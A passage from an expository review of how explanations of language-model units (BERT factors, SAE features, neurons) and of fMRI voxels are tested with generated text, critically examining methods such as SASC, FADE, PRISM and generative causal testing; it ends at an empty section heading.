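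The larger obstacle to applying the 88% to a real unit or voxel is that SASC returns a phrase even when no correct one exists. Suppose that SASC finds the right phrase for 88% of the modules that have one, and that a cutoff on the score passes 90% of correct phrases and 30% of wrong ones (both pass rates are invented for illustration). If every module has a correct phrase, as in the 54-module test, 96% of the phrases that pass are correct. If only a quarter of modules have one, 46% are. Nobody knows what share of a language model's units or a cortex's voxels have a correct phrase. It is safer to conclude from these tests that scoring candidates helps, because it did in all three settings, but this concerns only which of the five phrases to prefer.

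## Synthetic-text tests on units inside language models

Nobody decides in advance what the units in a real language model should respond to, so researchers have to judge an explanation of a unit by how the unit behaves, or compare it with what people wrote about the same unit. In 2023 Singh and colleagues did both for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

SASC generated explanations for BERT's "transformer factors", which are 1,500 directions in the model's activity. Yun and colleagues found them in 2021 using dictionary learning, a method related to sparse autoencoders. A factor's strength can differ between BERT's 13 layers, so each factor counts as a separate text module in each layer, making 19,500 modules. The explanations had an average score of 1.77.

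The scores fell in deeper layers, plausibly because those layers draw on more of the surrounding text, while SASC analyzes only three words at a time. The pattern may be specific to BERT and SASC, though. Puri and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in four layers of Google's later model Gemma-2 and got the worst results in layer 12 and the best in layer 20.

### SASC against human labels

Yun and colleagues had labelled some of the factors by hand. Singh and colleagues compared 31 of these labels with SASC's explanations of the same factors, using the explanation score for both. SASC's explanations scored higher for 19 of the 31 factors (61%) and averaged 1.6, against 1.0 for the human labels.

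The explanation score is an odd way to compare SASC with people, because SASC returns whichever of its five candidates scores highest on it. The people got one try each and weren't writing to score well on it. Picking the best of five can by itself add about half a standard deviation, which is nearly the whole gap. The result of 19 out of 31 is also not far from an even split, since a fair coin would land heads at least that often about 14% of the time.

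Singh and colleagues report every pair of scores, and SASC's higher average comes from two factors. One is the "mind" factor, where SASC scored 11.19. Without these two factors, the human labels average 1.1 and SASC's explanations average 1.0.

People labeled the other factor as responding to nouns in a row, as in a list, and this label scored −0.83. SASC's explanation, "different aspects of culture, such as art, music, literature, history, and technology", scored 9.83. But that explanation is itself a list of nouns, so a helper model asked to write phrases like it will probably produce more lists, whereas one given the human label may well write about grammar. If so, the human label was right about the factor and scored lower because it made a poor writing instruction.

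This problem probably affects many of the deeper factors. Eighteen of the 31 labels are for layer 10, where the human labels score only 0.2 on average. Several of these describe form rather than topic, such as "attributive clauses" and "transition sentence". A low score could mean that such a label is wrong, or that the helper model failed to write text with the form it describes. Singh and colleagues conclude only that SASC's explanations can be of similar quality to human ones, which seems fair.

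They also checked the explanations without using generated text. They trained simple classifiers to sort text using the factors, took the 25 factors with the most weight, and counted how many had explanations relevant to the task. The share with relevant explanations was 0.96 for sorting news headlines into four topics, 0.44 for telling positive from negative film reviews, and 0.35 for recognising emotions in tweets.

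The figure for news is less impressive than it looks. In the one run whose factors Singh and colleagues list, ten of the 25 entries are the same factor in different layers, and nine of those ten have explanations about sports. The topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology) are also so broad that many phrases would count as relevant, and the paper gives no figure for randomly picked factors. For emotion, the first factor listed was explained as "types of road interchanges". The emotion classifier was still right 75% of the time, so its factors carried information about emotion that most of the explanations did not describe.

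### Pass or fail on ten sentences

In January 2025, Gur-Arieh and colleagues reduced the test to pass or fail. A description passes if five sentences that fit it produce a higher mean response in the unit than five neutral sentences. They use Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write the sentences, instructing it to give literal examples that contain the words of the description, and neutral sentences that are "completely unrelated" to it.

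Descriptions based on the most activating text passed for 86% of neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a model from Meta. For SAE features from the same kind of layer, they passed for 56% in the base version of Llama-3.1 8B and 40% in GPT-2 small. The test is easier to pass for neurons, so this gap alone doesn't show that neurons are much easier to describe. A neuron's activity varies on nearly all text, so a worthless description should still pass about half the time. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so with a worthless description both means will often be exactly zero, and a tie counts as a failure. Consistent with this, one method passed for only 6% of the GPT-2 features, far below half. If every neuron description either works or leaves the result to chance, a pass rate of 86% means that about 71% work.

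The low-compute method describes a feature by the words it makes the model more likely to produce, rather than by the text that activates it. It did poorly alone but helped when combined with activating text. For another set of GPT-2 features, the pass rate rose from 44% to 60% when the explaining model saw both the activating text and the promoted words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer, more informative description makes a sentence written from it more likely to include at least one word that activates the feature, which is enough because they count only the highest response in each sentence.

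Generated text can also activate units that a corpus search misses. Some SAE features are "dead", meaning that no text in the corpus activates them, so there are no examples to summarise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features in Gemma-2, described them by the words they promote, and tested each with 150 written sentences and 1,450 strings of words it promotes or suppresses. At least one input activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, the state passed from layer to layer, but only 9% of those from inside the layers. Among the features that were activated, the written sentences worked for just 12%, while a start marker and a single word were enough for 73%. The results are therefore better evidence that the features can be activated than that their descriptions are right.

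### The choice of comparison text

Puri and colleagues take their comparison sentences from a natural corpus of web pages, court rulings, medical papers and computer code, because a language model may write odd text when told to leave out a concept. But a language model still writes the sentences that fit the explanation, so a unit that responds to tidy expository prose would respond more to those sentences whatever they were about. This difference in style mostly disappears when a language model writes both sets.

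One way to detect the problem is to test a unit with descriptions of other units. If these also score well, the score reflects something about generated text in general. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. They measured how often text written to fit a description got a higher response than comparison text. For descriptions borrowed from other neurons, the average was 0.52, where chance is 0.5, which suggests that their own test largely avoids the problem. But their comparison texts came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a language model, so the result is weak evidence about tests that use natural text for comparison.

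### Four measures of one description

FADE, the framework of Puri and colleagues, gives each description four scores. The first is clarity, their version of the synthetic text test:

$$\text{clarity} = \left| \, 2 \cdot \frac{\text{pairs where the fitting text has the higher response}}{\text{all pairs}} - 1 \, \right|$$

With ten texts on each side there are 100 pairs. If the fitting text has the higher response in 90 of them, clarity is $2 \times 0.9 - 1 = 0.8$. If it has the higher response in only 10, clarity is also 0.8, because the formula takes the absolute value. Puri and colleagues do this to give credit to neurons that signal a concept by a low response, so high clarity doesn't by itself show that the fitting text *raises* the response.

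Responsiveness is calculated with the same formula, but on natural text. Puri and colleagues take 500 sentences from a corpus, 50 from those with the strongest responses and the rest from lower response ranges. A language model rates how clearly each sentence expresses the concept, and the researchers exclude those that express it only partly.

Purity uses the same ratings to check whether the strongest responses belong to the concept. They rank the sentences by response and, at each one that expresses the concept, compute the share of sentences up to that point that also do. Purity is the average of these shares. If three sentences express the concept and they rank first, second and fifth, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/5, and purity is 0.87. (How far to trust this measure is a separate matter, since it depends on which sentences enter the ranking.)

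Faithfulness concerns what the unit does to the model's output. Puri and colleagues let the model continue 50 natural texts while multiplying the unit's activity by factors from −50 to 50, and a language model rates whether each continuation expresses the concept. If $R_0$ is the share that do when the unit is off and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any setting, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0, \, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

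A rise from 10% to 28% gives $0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2$.

The scores often disagree. The "belt" feature, which responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", has low clarity but high responsiveness and purity. The natural sentences that activate it most contain the word "belt", and a sample of 500 sentences probably includes few about trouser belts, which would count against the description.

Another feature has a description about the word "self" in object-oriented programming. Its responsiveness is 0.93 and its purity 0.81, but its clarity is low. The feature fires at only some uses of "self", and the description doesn't identify which ones. The description would convince someone who looks at the feature's top examples, but most new examples written from it would fail to activate the feature. This is a good argument for the synthetic text test, because the writer sees only the description and can't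 fill in what it leaves out.

The test has the opposite weakness with units that respond to several things. Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce trained a model to write descriptions with high simulation scores. For one neuron in Llama-3.1, the model wrote a description about names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". This description had a simulation score of 0.77 and did well on clarity and responsiveness, but its purity was almost zero. The neuron also responds to the word "is" in certain contexts and to some patterns in code. Puri and colleagues' description, about the word "is", had lower clarity and responsiveness but much higher purity.

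The same pattern appeared in a sample of 1,000 neurons, where the tenth with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest, and worse purity. Puri and colleagues attribute this to training on a single score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had earlier run a synthetic text test on descriptions from the same Transluce collection, which passed for 90% of neurons, more than with any other method. A collection can therefore score highest on that test even when many of its descriptions leave out much of what activates the unit.

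### Neurons and SAE features

Each SAE feature is supposed to respond to one topic, so features might be easier to describe than neurons. Puri and colleagues compared the two in layer 20 of Gemma-2, using descriptions from their own method.

| Units | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Features, SAE with about 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Features, SAE with about 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

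The SAE features have higher purity than the neurons, as their designers hoped, but lower clarity. Puri and colleagues found a group of features, like the "self" one, whose descriptions were roughly right but too vague to produce text that activates them. The larger SAE divides the model's activity among more features. Puri and colleagues suspect that each feature then responds to something narrower, so text written from a slightly inaccurate description is less likely to activate it.

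These scores depend on the descriptions as much as on the features. For the same 16,000-feature SAE, the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, had a clarity of 0.43, compared with 0.57 for Puri and colleagues' own. That difference is larger than the one between neurons and features. Clarity also rose from 0.53 to 0.61 when the explaining model's prompt included twenty worked examples instead of none. So it's too early to say that SAE features are inherently hard to describe. But the results do show that a unit with one meaning can still be hard to put into words, because that meaning may be very specific.

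### Several descriptions for one unit

A single unit can respond to unrelated kinds of text, such as recipes and chess openings, so PRISM, the method of Kopf and colleagues, gives every unit five descriptions. It collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's responses, sorts them by meaning into five groups, and has a language model describe each group. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, the descriptions included quantities, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an".

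Kopf and colleagues test a description by having a language model write ten texts that fit it, then comparing the unit's responses to these with its responses to 1,000 other texts. They pair each fitting text with each of the others, and the score is the share of pairs in which the unit responds more to the fitting text. This is clarity before the rescaling, so chance is 0.5. They report both the best score among a unit's five descriptions and the average of all five. The last column gives the score of a single description from an earlier method, by Bills and colleagues for GPT-2 XL and by Gur-Arieh and colleagues for the rest.

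| Units | Best of five | Average of five | One earlier description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1 neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the best-of-five scores, where PRISM beats the earlier method on neurons by a wide margin. This comparison favours PRISM because it counts the best of five descriptions, while the earlier method has only one. When Kopf and colleagues gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five descriptions taken from other neurons, the best of the five scored 0.65, about the same as the single description that Bills and colleagues had made for the right neuron. PRISM's score of 0.85 is still a real improvement on that baseline, and it suggests that at least one of the five descriptions usually fits.

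For a unit with several meanings, though, the average matters more. If a neuron responds to five kinds of text, all five descriptions should produce text that activates it, so the average should be high. An average of 0.65 suggests that many of the descriptions don't work. This may be partly because the method always makes five groups, whether or not the unit has five meanings. The groups also reflect what whole excerpts are about, which may not be what the neuron responds to.

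The SAE results are close to chance, which Kopf and colleagues take as further evidence that neurons are easier to interpret. Two details of their test may have lowered the scores. They average a unit's activity over texts of up to 512 tokens, both to choose the excerpts and to score the descriptions, so a feature that fires strongly at one word barely raises the average. They also give no credit for ties, which are the usual result when a feature is inactive on both texts. Puri and colleagues use the highest response instead of the average, and their clarity of 0.57 for Gemma-2 features corresponds to about 0.79 on Kopf and colleagues' scale.

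### Descriptions in a formal notation

*Semantic Regexes* aims to make descriptions more exact by replacing free English with a small formal language. A description can match an exact string, any form of a word, or any member of a category, and it can combine these patterns or restrict them to a context. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` matches any time followed by "p.m.".

On generated text, the notation had about the same clarity as the better of two methods that describe features in English. It scored 0.68 against 0.70 for features of GPT-2 small, and 0.57 against 0.59 and 0.47 against 0.45 for two SAEs on Gemma-2. Its purity was clearly lower, at 0.66 against 0.78 for GPT-2 small, and 0.58 against 0.77 and 0.59 against 0.75 for the two SAEs.

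Slightly narrow descriptions would produce this result, since they barely lower clarity but miss many of the feature's strongest natural examples. The language model doing the rating may also misread a notation it has just learned, but that probably isn't the main cause, since the gap in purity hardly changed when the researchers switched to a stronger model.

The notation's practical advantages are brevity and consistency. Its descriptions have a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for the better English method. When the explaining model received different samples of a feature's activating text, it gave the identical description 34% of the time using the notation and never using the better English method. This consistency makes it easier to notice that two features do the same thing.

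The researchers also replaced the helper model with people. They gave 24 colleagues who work with language models descriptions of 12 features, some in English and some in the notation. For each description, the participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the feature's strongest response to the three phrases minus its response to the near miss. The notation scored as well as or better than English on 9 of the 12 features.

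The near miss is useful because it can expose descriptions that are too narrow. If a feature described as "dogs" responds to all animals, a near miss about cats would show that the description is wrong. The study is too small to show how common such mistakes are, and the researchers deliberately chose features with accurate descriptions in both forms.

The results of such a test can depend heavily on how a writer reads the description. One feature responds to the phrase "expected to". Its English description added that the phrase indicates anticipation, so one participant wrote a sentence that only mentioned the phrase as a near miss, and the feature responded strongly. For a feature that responds to days of the week within full sentences, the notation did worse than the English description. The notation gave only the category, and many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which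 barely activated the feature. The English description mentioned "specific events", and people who read it wrote longer phrases that did activate the feature.

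## Testing explanations of single voxels in the brain scanner

Singh and colleagues also applied SASC to encoding models of the brain, explaining 500 voxels in each of three people. The explanations had a mean score of 1.27, lower than the average of 1.77 for BERT. Picking the best of five candidates probably accounts for some of the 1.27.

The explanations are often more specific than the categories in earlier brain studies, which used labels as broad as "emotion". One voxel in Broca's area, a part of the frontal lobe involved in language, got the explanation "physical injury or pain", based on sequences such as "infections and gangrene" and "pulled a muscle". Another voxel, in a frontal patch known to respond to faces, got "looking or staring in some way", based on "eyed her suspiciously" and "locks eyes with". Explanations about relationships, family and movement were much more common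 for voxels than for BERT's factors.

Voxels with better encoding models did not get better explanations. The correlation between a model's prediction error and its explanation score was 0.01. All 1,500 models predicted fairly well, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, good prediction doesn't guarantee that a voxel is easy to explain.

These scores describe only the regression, and testing the voxels themselves requires new scans.

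### From a phrase to a story

Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A generative framework to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, called their procedure for doing this generative explanation-mediated validation. Later versions of the same preprint have a new title and call the procedure generative causal testing (GCT). It works as follows:

1. The researchers fit two encoding models to each voxel from the podcast scans, one using LLaMA and one using OPT.
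2. They choose 500 well-predicted voxels per person that differ in what they respond to, and SASC finds a phrase for each from the LLaMA-based model.
3. They keep the 40 voxels per person on which the two encoding models agree most, and pick 17 of these by hand so that the phrases are diverse.
4. GPT-4 writes a story with one paragraph for each of the 17 phrases. After each paragraph, a new prompt tells it to stay consistent with the story so far but change the subject to the next phrase.
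5. The researchers check that each paragraph fits its phrase and raises the response of the voxel's encoding model. They generate eight stories per person and keep the best ones.
6. The same three people return to the scanner and read the stories, which appear on a screen at about the pace of conversation.

The stability score measures the agreement in step 3. Both encoding models predict the voxel's response to every distinct sequence of one to three words in the podcast stories, and the score is the correlation between their predictions. If a prediction depends on a quirk of LLaMA, the OPT-based model is unlikely to make the same prediction. But both models learn from the same scans and stories, so they can also make the same mistake, such as predicting that a voxel responds to cooking when it really responds to families. The stability score will still be high in that case.

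For each voxel, the researchers compare the response during its own paragraph, the driving paragraph, with the response during the other 16. Write $\bar{B}_{v,j}$ for the average response of voxel $v$ during the paragraph written for voxel $j$. The driving score is

$$d_v = \bar{B}_{v,v} - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j \neq v} \bar{B}_{v,j}$$

in standard deviations of the voxel's recorded response. A voxel that averages 0.5 during its own paragraph and −0.1 during the others has a driving score of 0.6.

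A high driving score is harder to get when several phrases in a story are related. The 17 phrases for participant S02 included "emotion", "emotional expression", "laughter", "surprise", "rejection" and "negativity". A voxel that responds to emotion should respond to many of the paragraphs written for these phrases, which raises its baseline. If five of the other 16 paragraphs excited it as much as its own paragraph, the score would fall by 5/16, or about a third.

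### What happened in the scanner

Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own driving paragraph than to the others, with an average increase of 0.198 standard deviations. Permutation tests, which compare the driving paragraphs with other paragraphs chosen at random, gave p-values of 0.020 for S01, less than 0.00001 for S02 and 0.009 for S03. These figures come from the preprint, because Microsoft Research's announcement that *Nature Neuroscience* had accepted the paper gives only the overall finding, without numbers.

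Each p-value covers one person's 17 voxels together, so it shows that the phrases work on average but not which ones work. A phrase that doesn't work still has about an even chance of a positive driving score, so the ten voxels whose scores weren't positive suggest that about ten others scored positive by luck. That leaves roughly 31 of 51 phrases that work. The true number could be higher, because noise can also hide a real response.

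S01 and S03 read only two stories each, so each of their driving scores depends on two paragraphs and is quite noisy. S02, the pilot participant, read six stories. This difference is probably the main reason the result is so much stronger for S02 than for S03, since both kept still in the scanner and S03's encoding models were slightly better.

The result of 41 out of 51 comes from highly selected voxels. The 500 candidates per person came from roughly the best-predicted 40% of voxels, and the 40 most stable are the top 8% of those candidates. The researchers then chose 17 by hand, which gave them some freedom to favor phrases that looked promising. The selection happened before the scans, so it doesn't invalidate the test, but a phrase for a typical voxel would probably do worse.

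The researchers presumably chose the best stories before scanning, since they describe this choice alongside their checks on the text. But one of those checks uses the encoding model, so the chosen stories may suit the model especially well. Antonello and colleagues argue that success links the explanations themselves to the brain, because they designed the stories from the explanations and not directly from the encoding models. This is only partly true, because GPT-4's prompt for each paragraph included both a phrase and examples of the word sequences for which the model predicted the strongest responses.

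The researchers also measured how other voxels that SASC had given the same phrases responded to the existing stories, which gives a better idea of how much the phrase contributes. The average driving score was 0.14 for these voxels and 0.19 for the tested ones, and both were statistically significant. Most of the effect therefore remained when the example sequences came from a different voxel. But some of the same sequences may have excited both voxels, so this comparison doesn't test the phrase alone.

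The timing of the responses is evidence that the text caused them. Responses peaked about six seconds after a key sequence appeared on the screen, which is normal for blood-oxygen signals. In S02, the response during the paragraphs just before and after a voxel's own paragraph was 0.119 standard deviations below baseline. A slow drift in the signal would have raised the response during those paragraphs too.

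The phrases also worked when people read the stories, although the encoding models were built from brain recordings of people listening. When S02 later listened to computer-voiced versions of five of the stories, the voxels still responded significantly, though slightly less than during reading. Antonello and colleagues suggest that the artificial voice may have weakened the response. Because the phrases worked for both reading and listening, they are unlikely to depend on the sound of the podcasts.

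### How large could the response have been?

An increase of 0.198 standard deviations is small, but it's unclear how large an increase to expect. For S02, the encoding models predicted an average driving score of 1.49, but the average measured in the scanner was 0.26.

The models predicted responses that were too large, partly because the paragraphs contain so much relevant material. A paragraph about measurements may mention more lengths and weights than several minutes of a podcast story, and the regression adds up their effects. Some predictions for single readings exceeded ten standard deviations, while the largest real readings in a session are around four.

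Antonello and colleagues therefore estimated a ceiling on the driving score. They start with $r_{\text{EM}}$, the correlation between the encoding model's predictions and the recorded response during the driving stories. This correlation is lower than it would be without noise in the scanner, so they divide it by the square root of $r_{\text{single}}$, the reliability of the voxel's response in one session. They measured this reliability by playing one podcast story ten times. Then they limit every prediction to the range from $-c$ to $c$, calculate the driving score that the limited predictions imply, and multiply:

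$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{EM}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{single}}}}, \qquad d_{\text{ceiling}}(c) = r_{\text{corrected}} \cdot d_{\text{pred}}(c)$$

The result depends on the choice of $c$. The table gives averages over the 17 voxels of S02, whose recorded driving score was 0.26.

| Limit on predictions | Predicted driving score | Ceiling | Share of ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 0.90 | 0.53 | 49% |
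| 3 standard deviations | 1.16 | 0.71 | 37% |
| 4 standard deviations | 1.33 | 0.83 | 32% |
| None | 1.49 | 0.95 | 28% |

The stories achieved about half of the possible increase under the strictest limit, the 99th percentile of real readings, and just over a quarter with no limit.

The ceiling is only an estimate, and scores can exceed it. With the strictest limit, 4 of the 17 voxels did, including the "birthdays" voxel, which had a ceiling of 0.21 and a driving score of 0.26. For two other voxels, the corrected correlation is greater than 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. This happens because their reliability is only 0.07 or 0.08, so a small error in measuring it changes the result a great deal.

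The ceiling also depends on how well the encoding model performs on the stories it is used to judge. If the model is wrong about a voxel, both $r_{\text{EM}}$ and the ceiling will be low. Reaching 49% of the ceiling therefore means getting about half of what is achievable with these imperfect models. Some other text might raise the voxel's response much further, but neither encoding model would help find it.

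### Food preparation and surprise

Two voxels of S02 looked similar before the scan, but the explanation succeeded for one and failed for the other. The ceilings in the table use the limit of two standard deviations.

| | "Food preparation" | "Surprise" |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted driving score, no limit | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Predicted driving score, with limit | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Correlation of predicted and recorded response | 0.32 | 0.19 |
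| Reliability in one session | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Corrected correlation | 1.17 | 0.47 |
| Ceiling | 1.24 | 0.47 |
| Recorded driving score | 0.60 | −0.14 |

The "food preparation" voxel reached 48% of its ceiling. One of its correlations was above 1, which is impossible, and capping it at 1 lowers the ceiling to 1.06 and raises the share to 57%. With or without the cap, the voxel had the second-highest driving score of the 17, after the "measurements" voxel, which scored 0.79.

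The encoding model predicted almost as large an increase for "surprise", but the voxel responded slightly less to its own paragraphs than to the others. GPT-4's writing probably isn't the cause, because the text did raise the encoding model's predicted response. Scanner noise isn't an obvious explanation either, since this voxel's response was about twice as reliable as that of the "food preparation" voxel. The encoding model probably learned something about surprise that isn't true of the voxel, though it still predicted some of the voxel's response over the stories as a whole.

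A comparison with an older kind of encoding model supports the same conclusion. This model describes text by how its words relate to 985 common words, so researchers can read off how strongly each voxel responds to a word such as "cook". For each phrase, Antonello and colleagues compared the model's map for the closest word with the actual responses to that phrase's paragraphs, using the 10% of voxels that the model predicts best. The correlation between the map for "cook" and the responses to the "food preparation" paragraphs was 0.43, while the correlation for "surprise" was only 0.08.

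S02's other two failures were "emotion" and "hair and clothing". For "emotion", the encoding model predicted an increase of only 0.41, perhaps because so many of the other paragraphs were emotional. For "hair and clothing", it predicted an increase of 1.30, but its predictions during the stories had a correlation of only 0.08 with the recorded response.

### What predicted success

Several clues might predict which phrases will work, and the most obvious is how well each paragraph fits its phrase. Antonello and colleagues used a language model to measure this fit as the share of three-word sequences in each paragraph that were relevant to the phrase. The paragraphs fitted their phrases well, but the degree of fit had an average correlation of −0.05 with the driving score, possibly because nearly all the paragraphs fitted well enough.

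The encoding model's predicted increase was more useful, at least for some participants. A larger predicted increase went with a higher driving score in two of the three participants, and the correlation averaged 0.19 across all three. Antonello and colleagues report a correlation of 0.67 for S02. If both figures use the same measure, the correlation for the other two participants averages about −0.05. With only two paragraphs per voxel, noise could easily have hidden a real relationship in those two participants' data.

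The stability score was the best predictor of the driving score. Antonello and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the two in all three people, though they show it in a plot without giving a number. They found it even though they had already selected voxels for high stability, which should weaken the correlation. The result suggests that the voxels they left out would have had lower driving scores.

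The wording of the prompt also mattered. The default prompt asked for a "long, coherent story" with several words related to the phrase. An alternative asked for an interesting first-person story with a plot and characters, and its stories raised the voxels' responses noticeably less. This is slightly surprising, because first-person stories are more like the podcasts used to train the encoding models. The default prompt may have worked better because it explicitly asked for related words. But the comparison uses only S02's six stories, and individual stories varied widely in how well they worked.

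S01 had the weakest result and the most head movement, averaging 0.273 millimetres between readings, compared with 0.108 for S02 and 0.102 for S03. The movement exceeded half a millimetre in 9.4% of S01's readings, but never for the other two. However, S01's encoding models were already much worse on the original podcasts, with an average correlation of 0.08 for the LLaMA-based models, compared with 0.15 and 0.17 for the others. Movement during the new stories can't explain this difference, so S01's explanations may also have been less accurate to begin with.

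Antonello and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the encoding models, because the text matched the phrases and raised the models' predicted responses as intended. This is the most plausible explanation for voxels like the "surprise" one. For S01 and S03, it is harder to rule out that some correct phrases failed because two paragraphs were too few. Scanning S03 with four more stories would be a simple test.

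### Two voxels at once, and two phrases for one voxel

A phrase might drive a voxel's response only because of what usually accompanies its topic. To test this, Antonello and colleagues chose pairs of voxels with unrelated phrases and had GPT-4 write paragraphs for the first phrase, the second, or both together. Each voxel generally responded to the paragraphs containing its phrase, whether or not they also contained the other.

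They take this as evidence that the phrases don't work merely because their topics often occur alongside whatever actually excites the voxels. The result makes some alternatives less likely. If a voxel responded to a calm domestic mood that usually goes with cooking in the podcasts, a paragraph that mixed cooking with something quite different would probably excite it less. But a voxel that responds to hand movements would still pass the test, because the cooking scene still includes hands and knives.

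The opposite arrangement tests whether one voxel responds to two kinds of text. This is reasonable to expect because an encoding model based on a single yes-or-no question about the text predicts most voxels worse than a full model does. Antonello and colleagues tested eight voxels in each of two people, with two phrases per voxel and two stories per person. For S02, both phrases came from SASC's summaries of the same encoding model, while for S03 each came from a different encoding model.

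Usually only one of the two phrases raised the response. If each phrase had the same 80% chance of success as in the main experiment, independently of the other, both would have succeeded for 64% of voxels. So the extra phrases were evidently less likely to raise the response than those in the main experiment.

The extra phrase may have failed because SASC focuses on the top sequences, as Antonello and colleagues suspect, or because the voxel has only one meaning. The second explanation seems quite likely for S03, because a voxel for which two encoding models suggest different phrases probably has a low stability score, and low stability is correlated with failure. The experiment can't distinguish a voxel with two meanings, one of which SASC described badly, from a voxel with one meaning and a wrong extra phrase.

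### Raising a response without explaining it

An encoding model can also pick text directly, without an explanatory phrase as an intermediate step. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, did this for the language network, a set of five regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond to language of all kinds. They treated the network as a single target by averaging its response over voxels and people.

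Tuckute and colleagues scanned five people as they read 1,000 varied six-word sentences, then used GPT-2 XL to fit an encoding model to the responses. They used the model to predict how the brain's language network would respond to about 1.8 million sentences from large text collections. They then showed three new people the 250 sentences with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest, mixed in with the original 1,000.

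The high-prediction sentences produced a response 85.7% higher than the original ones did, and the low-prediction sentences produced a response 97.5% lower. When four more people read the sentences grouped by type, the differences were in the same directions but smaller, at 12.9% and 56.6%. Across all 1,500 sentences, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.43. The researchers estimated that noise and differences between people would limit even a perfect model to a correlation of 0.62.

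Tuckute and colleagues provide stronger evidence of generalisation than GCT does, because their sentences worked in people whose scans were not used to fit the model. Antonello and colleagues found and tested each GCT phrase in the same person. However, Tuckute and colleagues also had an easier target, because a short test in the scanner can locate the language network in anyone, whereas a single voxel has no exact counterpart in another brain.

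Reading the chosen sentences doesn't make clear what they have in common. One sentence predicted to produce a high response was "Turin loves me not, nor will", and one predicted to produce a low response was "We were sitting on the couch." To find the common properties, Tuckute and colleagues collected ratings of ten properties from thousands of people and used GPT-2 XL to calculate how probable each sentence was. Among the original 1,000 sentences, the network responded more to improbable sentences (a correlation of −0.30 with log probability) and to those that people thought they seldom encountered (−0.41 with perceived frequency). It responded most to moderately grammatical and plausible sentences, and less to both ordinary sentences and near-nonsense.

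SASC would have trouble finding an explanation like this, because unusual wording is not a topic and a three-word sequence contains little evidence of how odd the whole sentence is. But an experiment that starts with an explanatory phrase tests a specific claim that can fail, whereas Tuckute and colleagues had to look for an explanation afterwards among properties they had chosen to measure.

Antonello and colleagues also tried to do without phrases. In one attempt, they fitted a new encoding model to the internal activity of LLaMA-3 70B. Then, while LLaMA-3 was writing, they used a technique called steering, shifting this activity at each word in the direction that the encoding model associates with a higher response. The shift has little effect if it is too weak and makes the text repetitive if it is too strong.

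The researchers targeted whole regions and scored the text with their original LLaMA-based encoding model, not in the scanner. At the right strength, steering raised the predicted response for S02 but not for S03, where the text suited only the encoding model used for steering. Even for S02, steered stories scored well below GCT's stories. Having GPT-5 finish the paragraphs made them less repetitive but didn't raise their scores to GCT's level. GCT's stories may score higher because a phrase like "food preparation" leaves out the peculiarities of the model it came from, so text written from it also suits other models.

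In the other attempts, the researchers tried to produce a checkerboard pattern of high and low activity in S02's prefrontal cortex. They used a decoder, a program that uses brain activity to reconstruct the text a person is hearing. They gave it the checkerboard as if it were a real recording, had ChatGPT tidy up the resulting text, and showed the text to S02 in the scanner. The text did not reliably produce the pattern. It was disjointed, with a letter "to be posted but not mailed" and a narrator whose age kept changing, and the encoding model predicted responses to it much less accurately than responses to GCT's stories. This part of the brain may also be unable to produce the pattern.

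A less ambitious version used an existing story that should vary a lot in how closely it evokes the checkerboard. The researchers added up the brain images recorded during the story, giving more weight to those that resembled the checkerboard, and the sum had a correlation of 0.67 with it. This result is less impressive if the weights came from the recorded responses, because adding up pure noise in the same way would also produce something like a checkerboard. The preprint describes the weights as based on predicted responses in one place and on recorded responses in another.

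### What "causal" means in this work

"Causal" means something different in each of these experiments. For Tuckute and colleagues, "causal control" means changing a brain area's activity by using a model's predictions of how it will respond. They succeeded by that standard, which does not require knowing which feature of the sentences raised the response.

Antonello and colleagues make a more specific claim, treating the explanation behind a paragraph as the cause and the average response as the effect, much as a drug trial treats a medicine and a patient's recovery. Because the researchers chose what people read, the difference in response must come from the paragraphs, their order or noise. It is unclear which part of a paragraph was responsible because, unlike a tablet with a fixed dose, "a paragraph about food preparation" can be any of countless texts, each with its own characters, objects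 and mood. Antonello and colleagues acknowledge that their test may not meet all the assumptions of the standard statistical framework for causes.

In their work on pictures, Golbari and colleagues use the strictest meaning. Their method, BrainCause, discounts responses to cues that merely accompany a concept. Looking only for high responses to "child", "clock" and "body part" picked out broad areas of cortex, which BrainCause's scoring narrowed considerably. A similar test of the "food preparation" voxel would need pairs of paragraphs with the same kitchen, people and knives, differing only in whether someone chops onions or kindling.

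## Testing explanations of brain regions

Neuroscientists usually describe the cortex in terms of regions rather than single voxels. A region of interest (ROI) is a group of neighbouring voxels studied as one area. Researchers can locate many regions with a short separate scan, which lets them find the same region in several people. They can then compare an explanation of a region with earlier findings about it and with explanations of the same region in other people. These comparisons are much harder for a single voxel.

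### From a voxel to a region

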